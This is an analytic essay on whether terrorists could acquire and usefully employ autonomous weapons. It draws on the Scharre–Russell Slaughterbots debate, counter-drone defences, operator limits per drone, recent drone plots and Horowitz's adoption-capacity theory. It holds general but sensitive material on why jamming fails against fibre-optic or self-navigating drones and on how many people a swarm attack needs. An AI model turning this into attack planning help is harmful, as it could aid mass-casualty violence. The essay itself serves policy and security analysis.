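# Skeptical arguments about terrorists acquiring autonomous weapons

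## The feared scenario and Paul Scharre's objections to it

An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Since the 2010s, scientists and humanitarian groups have campaigned for an international ban on such weapons. One of their main warnings is that small flying weapons will become cheap and plentiful, reach terrorist groups that want to murder civilians, and let a few people kill as many as an army could.

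Some skeptics say that autonomy would add little to what terrorists can already do with a truck or a rifle. Others say that terrorist groups lack the necessary money, skill and organisation, or that they would ignore a ban anyway. Paul Scharre is the best known of these skeptics and is hard to dismiss. A former US Army Ranger, he led the Pentagon working group that drafted the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, and he now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In the winter of 2017–18 he argued in public with the makers of a short film about killer drones, and most of the later debate covers the same issues.

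### Weapons, attackers and routes

The definition above is close to the standard one. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on the law and technology of these systems, likewise describes weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention after activation. The Israeli Harpy, for example, flies over an area searching for enemy radars and dives on one it detects, without anyone choosing the particular radar. Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* treats the Harpy as the exception at a time when nations otherwise kept a person involved in the decision.

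A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft that a person steers through a radio or cable link. Most attack drones in Ukraine are of this kind, and the pilot watches the drone's camera feed and flies it into the target. Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* describes the typical case, in which a pilot flies the drone until it has a target and then switches to autonomous mode so that jamming cannot stop the attack. A person still chose the target, so a drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. The boundary is blurry, however, because weapons gain autonomy gradually. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre compared the process to cars,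 which gain automatic braking one year, self-parking another, and eventually have no steering wheel.

A swarm is several drones that share information and coordinate with one another. Shield AI, a US company that Scharre visited for his book, wanted its quadcopters to enter an unknown building and map it together. The drones that struck Saudi oil plants in 2019, in an attack that Yemen's Houthi rebels claimed, do not appear to have been a swarm. According to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, each appears to have flown to preprogrammed coordinates without communicating with the others.

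The word "terrorist" also needs to be broken down, because it covers people with very different means. A lone attacker has only personal savings and skill. A small cell can pool money and divide the work, though each extra member makes the police more likely to notice it. An insurgent army that holds territory, as the Islamic State once did in Iraq and Syria, has workshops, tax income and time. A state-backed group gets weapons and training from a government, as Hezbollah does from Iran's. Some groups fit two of these categories. The Houthis, for example, control a large part of Yemen and also receive Iranian help.

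These attackers can build an autonomous weapon from civilian parts, obtain one by purchase, theft or capture (diversion), or receive one from a state sponsor. Not every route is open to every attacker. For example, a lone attacker might build or buy a weapon, but no government gives a new one to a stranger. The distinction matters because a claim that holds for one route can fail for another. Tight security at military depots does a lot to prevent theft, but it doesn't stop a hobbyist from building a weapon from civilian parts.

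### The film

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, released the eight-minute film *Slaughterbots* in November 2017, in time for a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The film opens with a product launch, where the leader of a fictional company shows a palm-sized drone that destroys a mannequin's head. He tells the audience that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that a $25 million order of his drones can kill half a city. Unknown attackers later use the drones to kill members of Congress and then student activists, and nobody can stop them. Russell appears at the end to say that the film combines technologies that already exist and to ask for action while there is time.

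Russell explained his reasons in an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He worries about how many weapons one attacker could use. Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because software repeats the work, and Russell thinks killing would scale in the same way once software makes the decision. An attacker could launch as many weapons as he could buy, which is what Russell means by calling them weapons of mass destruction. A senior Defense Department official had assured him that autonomous weapons posed no risk of taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue machine in the *Terminator* films, but Russell had never been worried about that.

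Russell's estimates in the same interview are evidence against a popular reading of his film, in which a terrorist builds the weapons at home. He thought a team could produce a harmless one-off, a quadcopter that finds a particular person indoors and hands over a rose, in a few months. He estimated that the film's miniaturised, mass-produced weapon would take a wartime crash project like the Manhattan Project less than two years. No terrorist cell could run a project on that scale, so on Russell's figures the weapon would have to come from a state's arms industry and reach terrorists by diversion or from a sponsor. He also granted that anyone with only a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, which suggests that autonomy adds little when the drones are few.

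### Scharre's reply and the exchange that followed

Scharre answered on 22 December 2017 in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, with *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He granted that the film worked very well as propaganda. As an argument for a ban, he wrote, it "fails miserably". The film's story, in his account, depends on four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots*, a commentary hostile to a ban, reproduces:

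- governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence against them exists;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre judged these four assumptions to range from questionable to "completely fanciful". The film's scenario requires all of them, so Scharre can be wrong about one, such as the assumption about defences, and still have a case against the scenario.

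Scharre also conceded that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop", and he compared it with the cars that terrorists drive into crowds. He denied that terrorists would get the film's weapon in the film's numbers, which would take diversion on a huge scale. That objection doesn't rule out home-built weapons, so it doesn't support the view that terrorists will never have autonomous weapons.

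Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, an assessment of drones as a global catastrophic risk, Turchin sums up their reply in three points that together answer Scharre's four assumptions. On mass production, they argued that nations may have an incentive to build large drone armies. This argument has partly held up, since states have mass-produced small lethal drones, but not the self-directing weapon against crowds that the film is about. Scharre himself told the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that tens of thousands of drones were at the front in Ukraine, but that people still steered most of them and the drones did not really cooperate.

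Their second point, that defence against drones is not easy, is discussed more fully below. Their third point covered Scharre's last two assumptions together, arguing that terrorists could gain access to many drones and use them in a coordinated attack. According to Turchin, Tegmark and Russell had made a stronger claim in 2015, when they and Toby Walsh suggested that individual terrorists might one day buy killer drones by the thousand or the million on black markets. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Scharre's assumption concerns governments that try to guard their weapons and fail, whereas Iran deliberately supplied drones to Hezbollah and the Houthis. If terrorists ever acquire military autonomous weapons in quantity, a willing sponsor looks like a more probable source than a poorly guarded depot, and better security would not stop a sponsor from supplying them.

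The four also argued that Scharre's doubts about a ban contradicted the historical record, and they still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction.

Scharre continued the debate into a third round in February 2018 with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. He said that he wanted only to show readers where the disagreements lay, not to argue. He observed that both sides agreed about what was technologically feasible but differed about politics and about how human institutions react to a new technology.

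Scharre then made a prediction, which is the most useful part of the exchange because events can test it. He cited two attacks from the preceding weeks, one by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one by three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. (Turchin, apparently writing about the same air base, gives 31 drones.) Scharre expected non-state groups to carry out more such attacks, at larger scales and with more autonomy, and eventually with drones that coordinate as a swarm. He thought these groups were unlikely to reach the scale and capability at which "weapons of mass destruction" would be a reasonable description.

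The amount of killing needed for that label depends partly on how it is defined. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms already qualify, both because of the harm they could do and because they are inherently unable to tell soldiers from civilians. The second reason is hard to square with *Slaughterbots*, in which the drones pick out individual faces. Scharre had remarked in December that the weapons in the film are fairly discriminate and that a ban might not cover them.

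The eighth chapter of *Army of None*, published later in 2018, seems to support the scenario that Scharre had disputed in his December article. Scharre set out to learn whether an amateur could make an autonomous weapon from products on general sale. "I was terrified by what I found," he writes. He followed a Shield AI quadcopter as it explored a house with no map and no pilot. He met a research group whose small drone had learned to find a crashed helicopter on its own, using image-recognition software that a researcher had downloaded and retrained. The robotics teacher at a science high school near his home told him that students had once taken two years to build a robot tour guide and now took nine weeks. Scharre ends the chapter by asking what would stop a technically minded terrorist from building a swarm of people-hunting weapons and releasing it in a crowded place. He answers that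 it might take some engineering and time, but that the know-how is available to anyone.

The chapter is good evidence that the ingredients are common, but weaker evidence that an amateur could combine them into a weapon. Nobody in the chapter builds one. The students build robots that run mazes and shift bicycle gears, and the helicopter researchers asked Scharre not to name them because their system was new and untested. The chapter also gives no estimate of how many such weapons an amateur could make. The book and the articles are therefore more consistent than their tone suggests. Scharre believes that a home-made autonomous weapon is possible and that no treaty will prevent it, but he does not believe that terrorists will have thousands of them, and he does not accept the film's remedy.

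### Whether defences would hold

"Every military technology has a countermeasure," Scharre wrote in the December article, as quoted by Mind Matters. He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or ensnare small drones, and that chicken wire would be enough to stop the ones in the film. Because the film also shows larger drones blasting holes in walls to let the small ones through, Scharre proposed using several layers of defence.

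The gap in this argument is that a countermeasure can exist without being deployed at the place attacked, such as a street market. Russell had made the same point to Crowder a few weeks earlier. He said he knew of no effective defence against large swarms. The Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large aircraft at a time, and defensive drones would have to wait "pretty much everywhere that someone might attack".

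Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, has since made the fullest case that the defender loses. Choussat (2026) argues that radio jamming has been the most important protection against drones in Ukraine. It sends drones astray by drowning out or falsifying the outside signals they depend on, either their pilots' commands or satellite positioning. Both armies now fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which leave no radio link to jam, and defenders have struggled with them. A drone that does all its processing on board has no such link either. One reader of the essay objected that satellite positioning remains a weak point. That is true of any drone that relies on it, so Choussat's claim holds only for drones that can navigate without it.

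Without jamming, the defender has to destroy drones physically, which Choussat thinks works poorly in cities. An interceptor can easily cost more than the small drone it brings down. Small drones are hard to tell from birds on radar, and buildings block the line of sight. Nets protect a road or an entrance but have gaps. Weapons that burn out electronics with an energy pulse lose much of their effect behind walls. He thinks each of these defenses can work locally, but somebody has to install it beforehand, and no city can install it everywhere.

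The war in Ukraine is the obvious test, and it gives some support to both sides. Choussat reports that 75 percent of some types of drone never reach their targets. This would support Scharre's argument about countermeasures, but the figure does not separate the drones that defenders stopped from those that failed by themselves. It also describes a front line where two armies have spent years building defences, and even there, by Choussat's count, drones cause 80 percent of casualties. Settling the dispute would require a success rate for defences against drones operating over a city without any outside link, which Choussat does not provide. His argument about jamming is technically convincing, but we can only guess how far the 75 percent would fall.

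Readers raised other evidence in the comments on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong. One wrote that of the thousands of long-range drones fired at Israel in the past year, only one could count as a success. He gave no source. Even if he is right, the Israeli record is weak evidence about small drones that start close to their victims, because the drones fired at Israel were large aircraft crossing closely watched airspace. Choussat himself says that interceptors are worth their price against large drones on fixed paths. Another reader asked why defenders could not use drones of their own. Choussat answered that they would need more of them, or better ones, because an attacker can concentrate everything on one spot. A third reader thought that interceptors might still be cheaper apiece, since they need less range.

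Choussat and Russell make the stronger argument about civilian targets. Scharre's chicken wire protects a building whose owner expects an attack, and most places where people gather have no such owner. How much this helps terrorists depends on the scale of their operation. A lone attacker or small cell with a handful of drones would find plenty of unguarded targets, but having so few drones would limit the number of deaths. Besieging a city, as in Choussat's essay, would take a vast number of drones arriving together, and defenders would have chances to stop an operation of that size long before launch. Several readers in the *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* discussion made this point, pointing out that goods are inspected at borders, big plots leak, and a programme that needs repeated testing is hard to hide. They took the danger seriously for groups like Hezbollah and the Houthis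 but doubted it for anyone smaller, and one doubted that even Hezbollah could keep such a programme secret from Israeli intelligence.

Choussat agrees that terrorists would not be the first to have these weapons. He expects terrorists to get them later, through smuggling or from a sponsor, once a few major militaries mass-produce autonomous drones. His forecast therefore depends on Scharre's first assumption coming true. Choussat concedes that most countries have so far had little motive to build drones for indiscriminate killing, because armies want weapons that can tell their own soldiers from the enemy's.

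## Whether autonomy gives terrorists more than simple weapons do

A terrorist who could get an autonomous weapon would want it only if it served him better than the other weapons he could get. Most attackers can get a car and a knife, and in many countries a gun. Skeptics therefore treat an attacker as choosing among the available weapons by how much harm they do, how reliably they work, what they cost and how likely he is to be caught while preparing. If a truck does as well on these counts, the marginal value of autonomy, meaning what he gains over the best simpler weapon, is close to nothing.

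People often confuse two questions: whether drones of any kind give terrorists more than trucks, guns and bombs do, and whether autonomous drones give them more than remotely piloted ones do. Most of the published evidence concerns drones in general, so it can mislead anyone who wants to know about autonomy.

### What makes a weapon attractive

In her book *Power to the People* (2020), the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin lists the traits of technologies that violent groups find most useful. These technologies are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective, multi-use, mature, commercially available and customisable. Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman published a similar list in 2007, based on research into preventing ordinary crime. Its initials spell MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable (easy to carry about), destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable,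 uncomplicated and safe for the user.

An ordinary camera drone does well on both lists, except in destructiveness. Software that picks its own targets would make the drone safer for the user, who could be somewhere else, and more destructive if he could launch many at once. But it would also make the drone less mature, more complicated and, above all, less reliable. The attacker cannot be sure that the software will recognise its targets on the day, and someone might notice him during any rehearsal, whereas a rented truck has neither problem.

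Nobody has empirically validated either framework, so a low score justifies doubt but not a prediction. Neither framework weights its traits, and an attacker might accept a weapon that fails on six traits because he badly wants the seventh. Scores also go out of date. Small drones entered the discussion of terrorism only in 2014, according to *Moving Targets*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Ten years later, *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) reported 1,122 incidents in which violent non-state groups attacked with armed drones.

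### RAND's comparison of 2008

RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, published *Evaluating Novel Threats to the Homeland* in 2008. The study examined when an attacker would do better with a drone or a cruise missile than with a vest bomb, a car bomb or a mortar. *Terror from Above* (Card, 2018) recounts that the researchers considered three results: dead or injured victims, damaged property and disrupted activity. They judged each weapon by the weight and type of its payload, its accuracy and its probability of reaching the target. A heavier payload needs less accuracy, which is an advantage for the car bomb.

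Drones and cruise missiles were best suited to getting past perimeter defences, attacking from abroad, striking several places at once, sustaining a long campaign and spreading unconventional weapons. RAND still thought few groups would adopt them, because of their "greater complexity, technological uncertainty, cost, and risks". The United States had plenty of poorly defended targets that cheaper weapons could reach. SpaceNews reported at the time that RAND called the category a "niche threat" and advised against spending heavily on interceptors.

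Card, a major in the Air Force Reserve, objected that terrorists attack to send a message, so they may prefer a famous, guarded target to an easy one, and that RAND had not accounted for the commercial drone boom, which was making drones cheap and easy to fly. Both objections are fair, and most of RAND's argument from cost no longer holds for small drones. Its argument about soft targets still holds, because cheap drones don't make a crowded street any harder to attack with a car. But Card's objections support the case for drones more than the case for autonomy. A remotely piloted drone can already get over a fence and let its user survive to attack again. Of RAND's five advantages, autonomy adds most to striking several places at once.

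### Why terrorist groups are conservative

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian explain why terrorist groups stay with familiar methods. A new type of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group. Testing it until it works exposes the group to surveillance and informers. Few members are elite engineers, and the old methods are good enough. By Byman and Subrahmanian's count, attackers used a gun or one of several kinds of bomb in more than four out of five terrorist attacks over the past ten years.

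That figure is good evidence of what terrorists usually use, but weaker evidence that they would turn down an autonomous weapon, because hardly any of them had the option. It also counts attacks, not deaths.

The same brief warns against dismissing adaptation. The September 11 attackers combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism. Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based group, used a drone in 2023 to drop one of its members into Punjab. Groups usually adopt a technology once it is on general sale or a state has proved that it works, and states may now be proving that autonomous weapons work. *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* (The Strategist, 2025) cites a Ukrainian analyst's estimate that Russia was launching about 50 drones a day that patrol the front and find their own targets. If such drones become routine, terrorists could adopt them without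 becoming more inventive.

### What the death tolls show

Terrorists have killed many people with simple weapons. A truck bomb killed 168 in Oklahoma City in 1995, one man with a rented lorry killed 86 in Nice in 2016, and one gunman killed 51 in Christchurch in 2019. Well-known drone attacks by non-state groups have mostly killed far fewer. For example, a Hezbollah drone killed four soldiers at an Israeli army base in October 2024.

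Some drone attacks have killed dozens of people. In October 2023, drones killed at least 89 people at a military academy's graduation ceremony in Homs, Syria, according to the Syrian health ministry, and no group claimed the attack. In September 2025, a drone strike killed more than 70 people at a mosque in El Fasher, Sudan. Local medics blamed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary force at war with the government. Both attacks happened in civil wars, so they are better evidence of what insurgent armies and state-backed forces can do than of what a lone attacker could do with equipment he can buy.

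A list of notorious attacks like this one can't show which weapon is more dangerous, because it leaves out the car attacks and bombings that killed nobody. Attackers have also often used drones against soldiers and guarded sites, where killing people is harder than on a promenade. A fair comparison would compare deaths per attempted attack for similar attackers and targets.

The tolls also cannot measure autonomy, because they don't separate what a drone contributed from what its pilot did.

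### How many people it takes to fly fifty drones

Autonomy matters most to an attacker who wants to fly many drones at once. Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022) point out in *Swarming Terror* that buying fifty drones is fairly easy, but most terrorist cells have only a handful of people to fly them. *Swarming Terror* cites an estimate by Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell that an operator's performance drops sharply beyond about four drones at a time. At that limit, fifty drones would need thirteen operators. A large, well-funded group might train that many, but Kallenborn and his co-authors think doing so is nearly impossible for a lone attacker or a small cell.

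The limit of four aircraft per operator comes from a 2008 study of supervisory control, in which the operator assigns tasks and each aircraft flies itself. Steering a drone through its camera takes a person's whole attention, so fifty such drones need fifty pilots. Better software may have raised the limit of four since 2008.

Attacking with four fully autonomous drones takes as many people as supervising them, and three fewer than piloting them directly. With fifty drones, full autonomy could take twelve fewer people than supervision and forty-nine fewer than direct piloting. Russell concedes that a few dozen drones may as well have human pilots. This is true for an army, but a cell of five doesn't have enough people to pilot that many.

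The shortage of operators makes large drone attacks hard for small groups today, which supports the skeptics. But autonomy would remove that shortage, so it is not a lasting protection against autonomous weapons.

Some large drone attacks need neither pilots nor autonomy in the strict sense. The Strategist reports that Islamic State and Hezbollah already use preprogrammed routes, which let one operator direct dozens of drones. The 2019 strike that suspended over half of Saudi Arabia's daily oil output appears to have used such routes. A drone's ability to choose its own target adds little against a fixed site such as an oil plant, but much more against people, who move.

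Autonomy doesn't increase what a drone can carry. Kallenborn and colleagues ask why terrorists would not simply use a truck bomb, as the Oklahoma City bombers did. The Strategist cites an analysis in which thirty drones carrying explosives could rival a car bomb. The article presents this as a warning, but a skeptic could cite it too, because the attacker would need thirty drones as well as the explosives. The article also grants that terrorists in Australia would struggle to get military-grade explosives. Russell could answer that a weapon that seeks out each victim wastes less of its force. That is true of the miniature weapon in his film, but he thought producing it would take a wartime crash project.

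### Accomplices, escape, assassination and fear

Jacob Ware expects terrorists to want autonomous weapons anyway. In *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*, published by War on the Rocks, he gives cost, traceability and effectiveness as the reasons. On cost, he relies on Tegmark's forecast that a small killer drone will cost little more than a smartphone, but that is hardly an advantage over a car the attacker already owns. His better argument is that autonomy would let one person do more damage with fewer accomplices who might reveal the plot.

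The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that terrorist networks keep their members apart to avoid detection, which makes it hard for several pilots to act together. Software can coordinate an attack without risky phone calls, and it replaces accomplices who might lose their nerve or inform on the others. A lone attacker in a truck has no accomplices to coordinate, so the advantage is for attackers who want the effect of a coordinated assault without assembling a team.

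Escape is a weaker reason for terrorists to want autonomous weapons. Ware quotes the military analyst P. W. Singer, who wrote that attackers would no longer have to be suicidal and that the next Unabomber or Timothy McVeigh would be far more lethal. These are odd examples, because the Unabomber mailed his bombs and McVeigh walked away from his truck, so neither needed an autonomous weapon to survive his attacks. An autonomous weapon would offer something new to a killer who wants to choose his victims as a gunman does while staying as far away as a bomber can.

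For assassination, drones of any kind have an advantage over trucks. Bodyguards can keep vehicles and gunmen at a distance, but only one drone has to get through. Attackers used exploding drones against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in 2018, and he survived. A pilot can recognise a president on a stage at least as well as software can, but autonomy helps when attackers have a long list of victims. Kallenborn and his co-authors use the term "mass discriminatory terrorism" for an attack on many chosen individuals that spares most bystanders, which is impossible with a truck or bomb.

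The fear an attack causes doesn't depend much on whether the weapon is autonomous. Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, argues that media attention could make a drone attack far more frightening than its physical damage would justify. In 2018, a drone sighting closed Gatwick Airport for two days and disrupted travel for 140,000 people, though no weapon was used. The first murder by a machine that chose its own victim would probably cause more alarm than another killing by a piloted drone, but later ones might not.

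Ware grants that a killer-robot attack is unlikely, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the threat is imminent.

### The plots of 2024 to 2026

Dass finds growing interest in drones among lone attackers and small cells, although most of their recent plots failed. One man pleaded guilty in September 2025 to planning an attack on a power station in Tennessee with an explosive-laden drone. A month later, Belgian authorities uncovered a plot against Prime Minister Bart De Wever that involved a drone. Kuwait arrested an alleged Hezbollah cell in March 2026 that had at least half a dozen small commercial drones. Sometimes the drone only supported an older method of attack. Court documents suggest that a National Guard member accused of planning a mass shooting at a Michigan base used one for surveillance.

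The largest alleged plot came in June 2026. The FBI announced the arrest of at least five people over a plan to attack a martial arts event with about 4,300 spectators at the White House, according to sUAS News' *FBI thwarts multi-drone terror plot targeting Trump’s White House UFC event* (2026). Anonymous officials said the plotters meant to use both explosive drones and snipers. The event went ahead without incident.

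Neither Dass nor sUAS News describes an autonomous weapon in any of these cases. The plotters turned to commercial drones, guns and explosives, much as Byman and Subrahmanian would expect. The authorities stopped several of them before an attack, and better target-recognition software would not have prevented the arrests. These cases are a biased sample, though, because they largely involve people who got caught. The White House case also gives some support to the view that autonomy would offer terrorists more than simple weapons do. A plot with at least five members in several states gives investigators many chances to discover it, and autonomy could have replaced some of the drone operators, though not the snipers.

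### Where the argument holds

The skeptics' case is strongest for a lone attacker who wants to kill as many strangers as possible. He can already do so with simple weapons, and, as Choussat points out, indiscriminate killing needs less autonomy. A drone may help an attacker who wants to reach a guarded politician or get away afterwards, but a remotely piloted one provides most of that benefit.

Whether autonomy gives a small cell more than simple weapons do depends on how many drones it has. Its members can fly a few drones themselves, but if they could obtain fifty working ones, autonomy would give them a capability that no truck or rifle could. The argument that simple weapons serve terrorists just as well is therefore weakest for attacks with many drones, especially if the cell wants to kill a large number of specific people.

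Insurgent armies have more people to spare. Without autonomous weapons, Islamic State had twelve drones overhead at one point in the 2016 battle of Mosul, a US general recalled. Its drones in Iraq caused alarm and delays but little serious damage, according to *Moving Targets*. Lawfare reports that non-state groups in at least nine African countries have used drones. Islamic State's branch in Mozambique, for instance, used them to identify targets and coordinate ground assaults on two towns. A commander who wants to see the battlefield gains little from a drone that picks its own targets, though he gains more once his enemy starts jamming.

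State-backed groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis, which fight well-equipped armies and can field many drones, have the most military use for autonomy. But they hardly need it to attack fixed civilian sites, which preprogrammed drones and missiles can already reach.

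## How much money, skill and organisation acquisition takes

Autonomy would most help a group attacking with dozens of drones but few people to fly them. Many skeptics think that groups short of people also lack the money, engineers and organisation to get such weapons working. The political scientist Michael Horowitz's theory in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) makes this claim precise enough to test.

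### Adoption-capacity theory

Wanting a new way of fighting is often not enough to acquire it. In Horowitz's theory, the spread of an innovation depends on its financial intensity and the organisational capital it requires. Financial intensity is how much money and other resources adoption takes. Organisational capital is a group's capacity to change its structure, training and habits to use the innovation.

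Expensive innovations favour rich organisations. Innovations that disrupt old routines favour new organisations, because established ones have more people who can block a change and members whose status depends on the old skills. Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* applies the theory to battleships, aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons as well as to terrorism. The theory implies that an innovation that is cheap and fits existing habits should spread to almost anyone who wants it.

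Outsiders can rarely observe organisational capital in a secret group, so Horowitz looks for three signs of it. The first is whether the group experiments. The second is how broadly it sees its task, since a group that identifies with one method, such as remotely detonated bombs, will find it harder to switch. The third is age, because he assumes that older groups are more bureaucratic. Age was the only one available for hundreds of groups, so his statistics rely on it.

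### Which groups took up suicide bombing

Suicide bombing is a good test of the theory because money cannot explain which groups adopted it. A bomb costs $150, according to one often-cited estimate. But suicide bombing demands a lot of organisation, because a group must find people willing to die, prepare them and keep replacing them.

Horowitz started with 823 terrorist groups from 1968 to 2006. He kept those that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person, which left 233 in his models. He then used logistic regression to estimate how each trait changed the odds that a group ever used suicide attacks.

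Older groups were less likely to have adopted the tactic. With motives, region and ties to al-Qaeda held constant, his coefficients imply that each extra year of age cut the odds by about 5 percent, while a strong link to al-Qaeda multiplied them by about six and a half. The effect of age was significant only among religious groups. A religious group in its first five years had a 50 to 60 percent chance of adopting the tactic, which fell to 27 percent by year fifteen and 15 percent by year twenty-two. For a young non-religious group, the chance never exceeded 7.5 percent.

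Some of the most accomplished groups of the 1970s, including the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, never adopted suicide attacks. The IRA judged its operations partly by whether its own members came back safely, which a suicide attack rules out. The Palestinian group Fatah did adopt the tactic, but almost two decades after it was introduced, according to FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008).

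Horowitz's measure of age is weak because it counts the years from a group's founding to 2006, even if the group dissolved earlier. A group founded in 1970 counts as thirty-six years old even if it dissolved before suicide vests were known. Some of his "old" groups may therefore never have had the chance to adopt suicide bombing, which would exaggerate the effect of age. He reports that adopters tended to be young when they first used the tactic, but a list of adopters leaves out the young groups that declined to use it.

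Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations*, go further. They reworked the case to correct what they saw as problems in his research design, and concluded that it does not support the theory. In their view, groups turn to suicide attacks because they need a way to get past technologically superior enemies. They also argued, in a discussion on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, that a group's size is a better measure of its flexibility than its age. If they are right, large insurgent armies under heavy pressure should be the first to use autonomous weapons, and a group's youth would be little help in predicting whether it will use them.

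Horowitz's finding about links between groups doesn't depend on the measure of age. Nearly every adopter up to 2006 had a direct or indirect connection to an earlier one, and most of these connections led back to Hezbollah or al-Qaeda. Horowitz acknowledges that some groups may have sought out a teacher only after deciding to adopt, but those groups would still have needed a teacher.

### What the theory implies for autonomous drones

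Horowitz's article is about suicide bombing, so applying it to drones is an inference. The money needed depends on the weapon. In early 2024 Ukraine was buying piloted camera drones for a few hundred dollars each. At $400 apiece, fifty would cost $20,000, which an insurgent army could easily afford and some small cells could raise. Explosives, spares and adapting the software would cost extra. Russell thought the miniature weapon in the film *Slaughterbots* would take a wartime crash project. Lack of money is therefore a good reason to doubt that any terrorist group will develop the film's weapon by itself, but a poor reason to dismiss crude home-built weapons.

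In one respect, autonomous drones require less of an organisation than suicide bombing did, because none of its members has to die. The group keeps its trained members and can recruit as before. A group like the Provisional IRA, which cared about its members' survival, would have had reason to welcome such drones. For a group that already flies drones, letting software choose the target is also more an improvement to an existing method than a new way of fighting, and Horowitz expects experienced groups to be good at improvements. He found that newer groups were better placed to adopt suicide bombing, but with autonomous drones the advantage could shift to older groups such as Hezbollah, founded in 1982, over a cell formed last year.

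Autonomy also replaces many pilots with a few engineers, who are harder to find. Commercial development reduces a group's need for its own engineers over time, because a company does the engineering once and sells the result to many buyers. If so, the theory predicts that autonomous weapons will spread slowly while each group has to build its own, and much faster once finished ones are on sale.

### Why having a weapon is different from using it well

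In the mid-1990s al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but it had never carried out a large suicide attack. According to Horowitz, it lacked tacit knowledge, meaning skill that comes from practice and that written instructions cannot fully pass on. Osama bin Laden sent some of his commanders to Hezbollah, despite their religious differences, to study its 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. In 1998 al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa. The National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* likewise argues that a manual can explain a terrorist technique but competence comes from practice, and that what works varies from place to place.

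Jackson's *Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups* (2001) draws on research about how companies adopt technology to distinguish a group's decision to seek a technology from its success in absorbing it. Both depend on factors including the group's outside contacts, leaders, money and people, and the technology itself. RAND's *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005) argues that a group trying to acquire a new weapon becomes more dangerous only if it learns to use it, so governments should deny the group safe places to experiment.

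Groups often learn from each other in person. *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth* (RAND, 2007) examined 11 groups in the Middle East, South America and Southeast Asia. The Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah trained Filipino militants on the island of Mindanao in return for a safe haven. In a demilitarised zone, the Provisional IRA taught Colombia's FARC guerrillas about mortars and urban warfare. FARC paid in cash, and the IRA reportedly used the zone to test its own weapons.

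Even the IRA, with three decades of experience, crossed the Atlantic for a place to test weapons. A small cell in a European city has no such place. Autonomous weapons probably need more testing than piloted ones, because a pilot can correct a mistake in flight, while the builder of an autonomous weapon has to find it beforehand. This argument applies mainly to home-built weapons, since a state's arms industry has already tested the finished weapons that a group might steal or be given.

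### The Islamic State's drone programme

The Islamic State's use of drones is the best-documented test of these ideas. Don Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in March 2025, describe the history of terrorist drones as long stable periods broken by short bursts of change. Until 2014, most groups did little more than experiment with them. According to one unsourced report from 2004, six Hamas members died while trying to build an explosive drone.

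The Islamic State was unusual in arming large numbers of commercial drones without a state sponsor between 2014 and 2018. A central body, the Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development, ran the programme and standardised the munitions. Front companies bought drones and parts from ordinary suppliers, which matters for export controls. The group could experiment in the deserts and cities it held, often with little opposition.

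This fits the theory fairly well, since the drones were cheap and the group's unusual assets were its territory and bureaucracy. But the Islamic State also had a lot of money and many fighters, so we can't tell from its success alone which of these advantages mattered.

According to Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, other groups mostly copied the Islamic State's methods from 2018 to 2024 without going beyond them. Copying was much easier than inventing, and the Islamic State's affiliates in Africa managed it without a manufacturing committee.

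The groups that did go further had territory, a sponsor or both. The Houthis moved from short-range weapons to drones with an estimated range of 1,500 kilometres, largely through Iranian designs and training. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that overthrew the Syrian government in 2024, made drones in Idlib province, which it controlled. Hamas governed Gaza and had Iranian help. Its drone programme continued after its leading drone engineer, Mohammed Zouari, was assassinated in 2016, and in 2023 it attacked Israel with 35 drones of a new type named after him.

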